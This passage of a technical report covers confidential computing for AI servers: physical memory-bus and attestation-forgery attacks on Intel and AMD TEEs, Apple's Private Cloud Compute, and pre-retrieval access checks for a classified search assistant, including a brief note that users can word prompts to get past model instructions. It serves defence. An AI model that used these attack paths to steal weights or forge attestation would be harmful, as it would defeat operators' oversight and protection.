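*Ascend-CC* (2024) is a research design of the second type, built on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it removes the host's processor from the trusted computing base, lets the accelerator control access to its own memory, and has firmware verify the sequence of tasks, so it addresses both of their objections to Blackwell. *Ascend-CC* reports that the design adds minimal overhead on large language models and requires no changes to the AI software.

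The approach has drawbacks. A processor that can't read the prompt can't filter it or search for relevant documents, so that work has to move to the accelerator or the analyst's device. The accelerator's firmware, which runs on processor cores inside the Ascend chip, must also perform more functions correctly. US agencies are largely barred from buying Huawei equipment, so they would need an American supplier to adopt the idea.

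Intel and AMD are developing "trusted I/O", which would let an approved GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, removing the staging buffer and much of its overhead. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Even with trusted I/O, the processor would remain in the trusted computing base, so the main objection in the SL5 work would still apply.

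## Physical attacks on trusted hardware: TEE.fail and related experiments

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the processor's TEE to run the virtual machine that controls the GPU. Between December 2024 and October 2025, university researchers broke the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors four times, with equipment that cost from $10 to just under $1,000. A fifth attack followed in September 2026. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists AI, finance and defence contracting among the fields that use these TEEs.

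All five attacks went through the server's main memory, which sits on removable modules outside the processor. Data travels to and from the modules over the memory bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the bus sees only ciphertext. The researchers exploited the way Intel and AMD apply the cipher, without breaking the cipher itself or learning the memory key.

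### Encryption that repeats itself

The memory encryption in these processors has to be fast and cover a great deal of memory. Simplified, it works like this:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption is deterministic because the same three inputs always give the same ciphertext. It also lacks freshness. The formula doesn't depend on when the processor wrote the data, so the processor can't distinguish the latest value from an older one.

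Suppose memory address 12 records whether an analyst may use a model, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A toy cipher multiplies the data by 7, adds three times the address, adds a secret key of 41, and keeps the last two digits. The last column shows a better cipher, which also adds 11 times the number of writes so far.

| Time | Data | Stored value | Stored value with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
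| 9:00 | 1 | 84 | 95 |
| 10:00 | 0 | 77 | 99 |
| 11:00 | 1 | 84 | 17 |

An eavesdropper who knows that the analyst had access at 9:00 can tell from the repeated ciphertext, 84, that the analyst has access again at 11:00. If the program were handling pieces of a secret key instead, the eavesdropper could build a dictionary of ciphertexts and use it to recover the key.

An attacker who can also interfere with the bus can replay old ciphertext. When a security officer withdraws the analyst's access at 10:00, the processor writes a new ciphertext, 77. If the attacker keeps the old 84 in place, the processor decrypts it to 1 and the analyst still has access. The replay produces no error because 84 is a valid ciphertext.

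The write counter solves both problems. The two 1s no longer look alike when encrypted, and if someone replays the 95 at 10:00, the processor decrypts it to 28, which is neither yes nor no. But the processor has to keep the counters where an attacker can't roll them back, and check them whenever it uses memory. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with each write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large model's weights would not fit in 512 megabytes, so returning to the old design would not help an AI server.

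### Five experiments

Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, as GPU confidential computing requires. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Experiment | Team | TEE and memory | Equipment | Access needed | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | KU Leuven, Lübeck, Birmingham | AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | A memory module's settings chip, and the host's software | Protected memory, and a tampered virtual machine that passes attestation |
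| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 | About $50 | The memory bus and the host's software | Power to read and change SGX memory; broken SEV-SNP protection |
| WireTap (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The memory bus and the host's software | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The memory bus and the host's software | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
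| DDRop (2026) | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | $159 in parts | A few minutes at the server, and the host's software | Protected memory and forged attestation on TDX |

Each memory module has a small chip that stores its capacity, which the processor reads. BadRAM made this chip overstate the capacity, SecurityWeek reports. Two addresses then refer to the same physical location, a condition called aliasing, and the host can reach protected data through the address that the processor isn't guarding. David Oswald of the Birmingham team told The Record that AMD's security technology rests on "the assumption that there is no aliasing". Some manufacturers leave the module's chip unlocked, so software alone can change it.

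AMD corrected this flaw with firmware, as it explains in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, and rated its severity only 5.3 out of 10. Intel's TDX and server SGX already checked for memory aliases at start-up, according to *Rogue Memory*, a page that reproduces the researchers' account.

Battering RAM got past startup checks for memory aliases. The team built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and creates aliases only afterwards. Professor Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven said the attack required limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

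WireTap and TEE.fail used interposers that read memory traffic without altering it. TEE.fail matters more for a new AI server because it works on DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as platforms the research covers. Chuang and colleagues also attacked a recent AMD Zen 5 processor that had "ciphertext hiding", which prevents the host's software from reading encrypted memory. The feature did not stop them from reading the memory bus, and they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine.

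Tapping a memory bus now looks less expensive than it once did. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an eavesdropper could learn which addresses an enclave used. The TEE.fail team cites that work as needing about $170,000 of equipment. The team bought its own equipment on second-hand marketplaces and assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Equipment prices leave out the researchers' time and skill, which would be the main obstacle for most attackers. But the first success is the hardest, and later attackers can start from the designs that the Battering RAM and DDRop teams have published.

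The TEE.fail attack required both an interposer and control of the host's software. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the team altered the operating system to make the secret pass through that channel. Neither a technician without a login nor a hacker working remotely could have done this alone.

### Why an attestation key is worth more than a secret

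Stealing an attestation key can do broader harm than stealing one model's weights. The thief can deceive anyone who relies on attestation from that kind of processor, for as long as verifiers accept the key.

On Intel's processors, a small Intel-signed enclave holds a key that Intel has certified for that chip. The enclave uses this key to certify other keys, which sign the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the chip's key from a server that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. They could then create their own signing keys and sign any report on any computer, including one with no TEE.

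In the last section, an agency's key broker released the key to its model only after checking a report from the server. A thief with a stolen attestation key could send the broker a forged report that lists the approved software. Because the signature is valid and the measurements match, the broker would release the model key, and the thief could decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The thief would not need to tamper with the agency's own server, because the attestation key could come from another server bought for the purpose. The attack works only if the thief can reach the broker and the broker accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip.

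GPU attestation can fail in the same way. A GPU's signed report is evidence that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, but it doesn't show which machine the GPU is attached to. The broker relies on the processor's report to confirm that trustworthy software collected the GPU's report from a GPU attached to the same machine. If an attacker forges the processor's report, the broker can no longer confirm this.

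Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications inside TDX. They passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the work with no TEE protection. One of the two applications they attacked this way was a chat interface for a language model. An analyst using such a service would see a successful check and type prompts that the operator could read. The researchers didn't have to break the GPU. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip, with no removable module, so these interposers would not fit there.

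AMD keeps each chip's attestation key out of main memory, which protects it from a bus tap. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, released in 2021, that extracted the root seed used to derive the chip's attestation keys. An attacker with the seed could presumably also compute keys for newer firmware, so an insecure chip could pass as an updated one.

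### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

DDR5's redesigned command format happens to make the aliasing used in Battering RAM impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, in which an interposer makes a memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in place. The paper compares the encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which nobody can tell that a line is missing. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, this one is compact and runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

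On Intel TDX, the team used lost writes to corrupt the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. They got two main results:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, and the victim's attestation still looked normal afterwards.
- They started a virtual machine with software of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

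The second result undermines advice Intel gave a year earlier. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommended a stronger memory mode called cryptographic integrity, available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against aliasing. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop them from tampering with someone else's virtual machine but not from forging the measurement of their own. An agency should still turn it on if its servers support it, since it blocks the debug-mode attack, but it does not make a TDX report trustworthy when someone may have had access to the memory bus.

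Other attacks from 2026 needed no physical access, so physical security would not stop an attacker who already controlled the host remotely. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect traffic inside an AMD processor so that important memory protections never start. The attacker can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report. *SKYFALL* leaks data from SEV-SNP virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD has assigned it the vulnerability number CVE-2026-40671.

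### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel says its memory encryption only partly keeps data secret from someone with physical access and does not stop that person from altering or replaying it. It says it published these limits in 2021, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Arm gave a similar answer about its own design, according to Red Hot Cyber.

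The companies are consistent, and every security product has to exclude something. Whether this exclusion is acceptable depends on who controls the room.

The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is hardest to accept in a public cloud. Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider. But the provider owns the building, employs the technicians and runs the host's software, so it has both the physical and the software access that these attacks need. The TEE still helps against other customers and against hackers who take over the host from outside, apart from software flaws such as Mior. It also forces a dishonest administrator to get to the right server or recruit someone who can. It can't protect a customer from the provider as a whole, or from a government that orders the provider to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such orders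 among the ways an attacker could get access. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) notes that supporters promote confidential computing as a way for Europe to have "sovereign" clouds. If a European ministry buys it mainly for protection from a foreign government with legal power over its provider, the manufacturers have excluded that threat.

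In a leased data hall, the agency owns and administers the servers while a landlord runs the building. The landlord's electrician might plant an interposer but has no control over the operating system. However, a hacker could gain that control later, and DDRop needs only one visit because the rest of the attack runs in software. Locked cages, seals on server cases and inspections after every maintenance visit would therefore add a lot of protection. If the agency lets the landlord's staff replace parts unsupervised, it is in nearly the same position as a cloud customer.

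Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes the most sense in a guarded government room, where the agency controls entry with guards, alarms and access rules. Even there, someone could fit an interposer or a modified memory module before delivery, and a cleared employee might be allowed both to administer a server and to open it. The agency can inspect new hardware and give those two jobs to different people. The TEE is then still useful, because it prevents an administrator who has no physical access to the server from reading the weights.

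No room protects against an attestation key stolen elsewhere. For that, the agency has to change what its key broker accepts.

### Checking whose machine it is

A quick fix to the encryption is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reports that AMD is adding physical protection to the back of some chips, apparently in its Versal line of programmable chips. That would not stop an interposer, which works on data that has already left the chip. The draft SL5 standard also calls for tamper protection, but in accelerators.

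Ordinary attestation identifies a machine's hardware and software but not its location. Most current proposals add a check on who manages the machine. SC Media describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack that silently diverts a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this kind of relay.

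As a simple remedy, Sakurai proposes that organisations certify the processors in their own servers. Every major server TEE gives the processor a unique number, which the server's owner records and signs a certificate for. A verifier first carries out the usual attestation, then confirms that the number in the manufacturer's evidence matches one in the owner's certificates. This can defeat a key stolen from an attacker's own Intel chip, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that chip, which the server's owner has not certified. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TEEs.

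Similar schemes are available or under development:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel only |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, through a shared registry | Costly checks and a majority vote for each addition |
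| TEE Anchor | The owner | A prototype so far, tested for Arm only in an emulator |

An agency with a fixed set of servers probably needs only a list of its own chips. It knows which processors it bought, and it can remove one from the list without waiting for the manufacturer. The shared registry makes more sense for blockchain networks, where strangers contribute machines.

All of these schemes rely on the owner's physical security, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The schemes also accept a listed chip even if someone stole its key before delivery. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant secrets when the server arrives, which some Intel processors allow. Caliptra's owner identity, which the agency sets up on delivery, serves a similar purpose.

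## Operating system and model server: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation identifies the software a server started with, but it doesn't show whether that software keeps user data private. Inside a TEE, the operating system and the model server handle every prompt in readable form. They could write it to a log, leave it on a disk or expose it to an administrator. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to prevent all three, so that even Apple can't read its users' data. PCC handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. It is a consumer service, but its public documentation covers every layer from the chip to the application.

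Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first technical description of the system, begins with ordinary ways that cloud providers can expose users' data even when their privacy policies forbid it. A new release may log more than the last one. A load balancer that decrypts traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may copy users' data by mistake, and a criminal with that administrator's password can steal it.

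### The five requirements

Apple's first requirement is stateless processing, meaning that a server (a node, in Apple's terms) uses a request's data only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes, and the system regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle user data in case any remains. The disk has stronger protection. At every restart, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave creates a new random encryption key for the disk's data volume and never saves the key, so nobody can read what the node wrote before the restart. Between restarts, stateless processing still depends on the software deleting user data correctly.

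The second requirement is that technology must enforce the guarantees, rather than staff following rules. A node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and the list can't change while the node is running. The system also blocks just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new code as it runs, because an intruder could use it to run code that Apple never signed. Load balancers and gateways never get the decryption keys, so a mistake in one of them can't expose a prompt.

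The third is that nobody has privileged access to a running node. PCC's operating system is a reduced version of iOS and macOS. It has no remote shell, the usual tool for running commands on a distant server, and no interactive debugger or general-purpose log. Engineers get only measurements and log entries whose format Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance. A programmer debugging an ordinary server can add a line of code that logs the whole prompt, but on PCC that log entry shouldn't leave the node, because it matches no approved format.

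Apple's fourth requirement, non-targetability, is that an attacker should be unable to target one person without attacking the whole system. Apple assumes that someone with great skill and physical access might break into a few nodes, so it tries to stop that attacker from steering a chosen user's requests to those nodes. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the routing information doesn't identify the user. Each device encrypts its request so that only a few nodes can decrypt it. If a fleet had 1,000 nodes and each device encrypted its request for 10 of them, one compromised node could decrypt about 1 percent of requests, and the attacker could not choose which users' requests those were.

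PCC also has to reject unauthorized users without learning who its users are, so it uses blind signatures. In a toy version of the signing step, Apple raises a number to a secret power, 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3 and taking the remainder again, which should give the original number.

1. The device picks 5 as its credential and 2 as a secret mask. It multiplies 5 by 2³ and sends Apple the remainder, 7.
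2. Apple checks that the user is entitled to the service, signs the 7 and returns 28.
3. The device divides by its mask and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5.

When the device later presents 5 and 14, Apple can tell that it signed the credential but can't connect it to the 7 it saw earlier. Real credentials use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The last requirement is that outsiders can check the software. Apple records a hash of every production release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected. Devices send data only to nodes whose attestation matches an entry, so Apple can't secretly give one node special software. But Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after logging it, so a phone can send data to a release that no outsider has examined. A malicious release would still be risky for Apple, because the log could help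 researchers find it later and prove what it did.

### One request from phone to answer

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email thread.

1. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the name of the model and a few settings.
2. It contacts PCC through the relay, using a single-use credential. The load balancer returns a small group of nodes that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its attested software with the public log.
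4. It encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key for the nodes that passed.
5. A node decrypts the request. One process does the initial handling in its own area of memory, and the model then writes the summary.
6. The node returns the summary through the encrypted channel and deletes the request.

In NIST's account of zero trust, the organisation's policy engine decides whether a laptop is fit to connect. In PCC, the phone also checks the server, acting as a policy decision point and rejecting the server if it is unfit. An agency could build the same check into its analysts' laptops.

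### What outside researchers found

The security firm Trail of Bits called the design exceptional in *PCC* (2024) and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services. Apple then announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) that researchers could run PCC's software in a virtual machine on a Mac, read the source code of some important components and earn up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw.

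A researcher at Sentry used that virtual machine to find a flaw in the program that prepares a node at start-up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program unpacked archives without checking where their contents would go, so an attacker who controlled an archive could write files anywhere on the node. A function that should have validated the configuration was empty in the published source code, and a hash check was optional. The researcher used the flaw to redirect the node's operational data, including data about the model's work, to his own server. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes an attacker "in a privileged network position" who might leak sensitive information, and lists the release that fixes the flaw. Apple paid $150,000, the most its 2024 price list offers for an attack from that position.

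As with MegaRAC, the faulty program was genuine and signed, so a phone that checked the node's software would have found nothing wrong. The case is still evidence in favor of Apple's openness, since an outsider found the flaw with tools Apple had released.

Other parts of the design are harder to check. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and points out that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user's request and send it to a compromised node. Independent auditors examine PCC, most recently for the year to April 2026, but their reports cover how Apple sets up and verifies nodes. Apple states that the reports give no assurance about its AI services.

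Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) accepts that PCC probably keeps Apple and its hosting partner out of users' data, but objects that AI agents can still disclose that data to others. An agent that books a dinner may put the guests' allergies and other private details into a search query, which reveals them to the search company however secure the node is. An agency's AI agent poses the same risk, because an attested node can still send information to the wrong place if the agent instructs it to.

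### The move to Google's cloud

In June 2026 Apple began running some PCC requests on Google's servers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements are unchanged, but the hardware now includes Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host so that outsiders can inspect it too.

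In addition to using the TEE, Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and extends its ban on privileged access to that software. It also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation to use at least two roots of trust from different vendors.

The ledger works like the lists of certified processors that Sakurai proposed after TEE.fail, and the second root of trust is another obstacle for an attacker with a stolen Intel key. Neither stops an interposer inside a listed server, so Apple still depends on Google's physical security. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

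Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, now grades cloud AI on four levels. Level 0 relies on policies and promises, and level 3 adds defences against side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and supply-chain tampering. The scale is useful for comparing suppliers, though Apple wrote it and reserves the top level for designs like its own.

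These services are also becoming less strictly stateless. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a large revision of Apple's PCC security guide in July. The new contents list, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes an agent that holds conversations and uses tools with "bounded cross-request state", so some information now survives from one request to the next. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces persistent memory for Google's comparable service. People want assistants that remember earlier work, and analysts will too. When a service keeps data between requests, its designers have to protect stored data as well as data in use.

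### Protecting the model as well as the prompt

Apple owns the models it runs in PCC and focuses on protecting users' data. An agency may also need to protect the model weights, perhaps from the company that hosts the servers. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers protection of both data and weights, using a secure loader, a procedure for preparing the model, and an environment for building the loader.

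The loader is the program inside the TEE that decrypts the weights and runs the model. It contains no secrets of its own, because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. It can also be generic, so an agency could review one loader carefully and use it for many models.

Preparing a model mainly means encrypting its weights and deciding where to keep the key. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place, but it exposes the key to an intruder in the control plane. The owner can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but then has to build and secure that service. The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this third option. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server has to load the weights.

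The build environment turns source code into the program that runs. If either the hosting company or the model's owner builds the loader alone, the other can't be sure that nothing was added. The best answer is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Each party builds the loader separately, and they compare the results. If an intruder planted code on one party's build machine, the files would not match.

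Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systemic risks, which come with the hardware and software a system relies on, from introduced risks, which the system's builders create.

| | Systemic risk | Introduced risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A flaw in the processor's TEE | A key policy that lets too many people decrypt the weights |
| Who can correct it | Usually the supplier | The system's builders |
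| Main response | Follow disclosures and install patches quickly | Review the design and hire people to attack it |

The split between introduced and systemic risks is useful for assigning work, but how a risk is classified depends on the organization. The start-up flaw in PCC was an introduced risk for Apple, but it would be systemic for an agency that bought a similar product, and the agency could only wait for the fix. Some failures involve both kinds of risk. If an agency retires a loader because of a flaw but forgets to cancel the loader's access to the key, an attacker can start the old loader and use the flaw to get the weights.

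*OpenPcc* (2026), a research design for confidential model serving on ordinary server hardware, suggests that agencies may not need Apple's chips to build a similar system.

### What the usual government measures add

Most government servers run a general-purpose operating system, usually Linux, and agencies secure it with well-established measures. Each covers part of what PCC does.

Mandatory access control lets a central policy, rather than individual users and programs, decide who can access what. On a standard Linux server, the root account can read any file. SELinux, an extension that the NSA developed and released in 2000, makes even root obey the policy. The policy might let the model server read the weights and respond to the gateway but never open another network connection. If a malicious prompt exploited a bug in the model server, the attacker could read the weights in memory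 but would have no direct way to send them out. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the policy, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat it.

Hardening baselines are lists of secure settings. The best known in the Pentagon are DISA's Security Technical Implementation Guides, which require steps such as turning off unneeded services and recording logins. They prevent careless mistakes on thousands of machines at once. They also make a general-purpose system safer to administer, but Apple removed the administration tools from PCC nodes, so a PCC-style node would need exceptions from rules about remote logins and local audit files. An inspector with a checklist might count each exception as a failure.

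A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. A platform that requires signed containers starts only those signed with an approved key. This keeps unapproved software from starting, much as PCC's list does. The check offers less protection once a container is running, because many model servers use Python, and an intruder inside an approved container may be able to run new code through the Python interpreter. An agency can come closer to Apple's rule by making the container's files read-only and removing tools that the model server doesn't need.

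A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into compartments and allows only the communication its designers have listed. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. Because the kernel does so little, people can check it thoroughly. seL4 is a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C that can serve this purpose, and in 2009 researchers in Australia published a mathematical proof that its code matched its specification. Linux has tens of millions of lines and no such proof.

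On an AI server, a separation kernel could keep the network software in one compartment and the model server in another, with a single channel for prompts and answers. The GPU driver makes this difficult because it is large, partly closed-source and written for ordinary operating systems. It would also have to run in the compartment that holds the model weights, so the kernel could limit where a compromised driver sends the weights but couldn't stop it from reading them.

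For a new AI server, the best first steps are probably a read-only system image and a strict SELinux policy, because both work with existing GPU software. Separation kernels make more sense in the systems around the server, such as a gateway whose job is simple enough to verify.

### Audit logs and emergency access

An agency could keep Apple's reduced operating system and its signed code almost unchanged. The other features conflict with duties that a government has and Apple doesn't.

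| Apple's choice | What an agency needs | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no requests | Records for audits and investigations | Send an encrypted copy to a separate archive |
| No administrator access | A way to repair a broken server quickly | Erase the node's secrets before opening it |
| Anonymous users | To know who asked, and with what clearance | Identify users at the gateway |
| Public log of software | To keep some software secret | An internal log that a separate office checks |

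Private Cloud Compute's stateless design conflicts most sharply with the government's need for records. A 2021 White House memorandum told civilian agencies to keep most security logs searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. Since 2012, national policy has required agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks, partly to catch insiders. If an analyst spends months asking a model about programs unrelated to the analyst's job, investigators will want to see the questions, but a perfectly stateless system would have deleted them.

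Much of the monitoring can be done without reading prompts or responses. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies event records for security teams that contain a request number, policy version and error type, but no prompts or responses. Combined with the user's identity from the gateway, these records would show, for example, that an analyst sent 900 requests at night.

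A node could encrypt each prompt and answer and send them to an archive before deleting its own copy. A separate hardware device, not the node, would hold the decryption key and would decrypt one record at a time, after officials from two different offices had approved the request. This would let investigators read prompts, with a record of each access, while administrators still could not. The archive would be a new target for attackers, since breaking into it would expose months of an agency's prompts and answers. The agency should keep the content for as short a time as the law allows and archive the most sensitive compartments separately.

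Emergency access is easier to reconcile with Apple's design. When a PCC node fails, Apple's engineers can't log in, and a restart erases the data volume. That protects users but may also destroy traces of an intruder. An agency could add a maintenance mode that erases the node's keys and user data before opening a shell. The node's attestation would change, so laptops and key brokers would reject it until it restarted normally. Engineers could then reproduce the fault with invented prompts. Even this may be too slow for a military unit that urgently needs its only server, and a second server is a better remedy than a backdoor.

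In a Federal News Network commentary, Anand Kashyap, who heads the security company Fortanix, argues that classified systems need this protection even without an internet connection, because an air gap does not stop an administrator with a console login. He is right about that, although his company sells products for the purpose. He also argues that attestation gives the officials who approve classified systems stronger evidence than documents and periodic audits do. Those officials would still need someone to examine the software itself. For a secret system, they would have to find and pay examiners with clearances, because outsiders like the researcher at Sentry could not inspect it.

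## Applications: an AI assistant that searches classified files

A server can pass every hardware and software check and still show a Top Secret file to someone cleared only to Secret, because the approved software may lack the right access rule. Suppose an agency's AI assistant searches a single index of Secret and Top Secret files, and an analyst cleared to Secret asks which ships a northern port can repair.

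Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each file into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the program turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and puts those passages in the model's prompt. The model uses them to write an answer.

The United States normally keeps Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks. An analyst on the Secret network could therefore reach this index only through a cross-domain solution, a guarded device that passes approved data between networks. A separate index for each level would avoid much of this difficulty, but compartments would still divide the files within each level.

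### The access rule

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out the standard mathematical model of classified access for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Each file has a level and a set of compartments, and each user has a clearance and a set of compartments. With Confidential as 1, Secret as 2 and Top Secret as 3, a zero-trust version lets the assistant use a file only if four conditions hold:

- clearance(user) ≥ level(file)
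- compartments(file) ⊆ compartments(user)
- the user's device has passed attestation
- the user's purpose is one the file permits

The symbol ⊆ means the user holds every compartment on the file. The analyst has a Secret clearance and one compartment, ORCHARD (invented for this example), and is using an attested laptop for an assignment on port logistics. All three files below may be used for that purpose.

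| File | Level | Compartments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the port's docks | Secret (2) | ORCHARD | Allowed |
| Informant's account of the shipyard | Secret (2) | ORCHARD, LANTERN | Refused, because the analyst lacks LANTERN |
| Assessment of the port's role in a war | Top Secret (3) | None | Refused, because 2 is less than 3 |

A colleague with a Top Secret clearance but no LANTERN approval could not see the informant's account either. If the analyst's laptop failed attestation, the rule would block access even to the dock inventory.

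Purpose is the weakest of the four conditions. If users pick their purpose from a menu, a dishonest user will pick whichever one grants access, so the agency should take the purpose from a supervisor's record of assignments.

The rule also depends on correct labels. If a clerk wrongly marks the wartime assessment Secret, the analyst gets it. American classified documents usually have a marking on each paragraph as well as on the whole document, so the assistant could show the analyst the Secret paragraphs of a Top Secret file. That would make it more useful, but an error in splitting the file could put a Top Secret sentence under a Secret label, so using the whole file's label is the safer default.

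### Why the check comes before retrieval

A careless developer might let the search cover every file and instruct the model not to reveal Top Secret material. The model would usually follow the instruction, but a persistent user could find wording that gets around it. A filter that compares the answer with the Top Secret files would miss a paraphrase. For example, the model might reply that the port can repair two frigates "until March", using a date from the wartime assessment without matching any sentence in it.

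Filtering the search results before they reach the model is better but still leaks information. If the search picks the five closest passages and then removes four that the analyst may not see, the analyst can infer that restricted files discuss this port, and could repeat the question for other ports to learn which ones secret reports cover. The program should therefore narrow the index to permitted files before ranking passages. The analyst then gets the five best permitted passages, and the restricted files have no effect on the result.

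The check also belongs outside the model. In NIST's terms, the search service is the enforcement point, and it sends each request to a separate decision point that compares labels in ordinary code. The agency can approve that code under the application pillar of the Pentagon's program. The service takes the analyst's identity from the login, so typing "I am cleared to Top Secret" has no effect on the check. Reviewers can test the code on every combination of labels, whereas a language model has too many possible prompts to test them all.

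An index of embeddings should carry the highest classification level and all the compartments of the files it was built from, because embeddings can reveal the original text. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University recovered 92 percent of short texts word for word from their embeddings.

### The label on the answer

An answer takes the highest level among its sources and all of their compartments:

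level(answer) = max(levels of the sources)

compartments(answer) = union of the sources' compartments

Suppose a colleague with a Top Secret clearance and ORCHARD access asks the same question, and the prompt includes the dock inventory and the wartime assessment. The answer is Top Secret (the higher of 2 and 3) and carries ORCHARD. The analyst can't receive it. Neither can someone with a Top Secret clearance but no ORCHARD access, although that person may read the assessment itself.

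The rule is strict because nobody can reliably tell which source influenced which sentence. It matches the second half of Bell and LaPadula's model, under which a program that has read Top Secret data may not write to a Secret file. An answer can therefore get a higher label than its content requires. The colleague's answer is Top Secret even if the assessment contributed nothing to it. When someone needs an answer to share, the assistant could offer to search only Secret files, or an authorised official could review the answer and lower its label.

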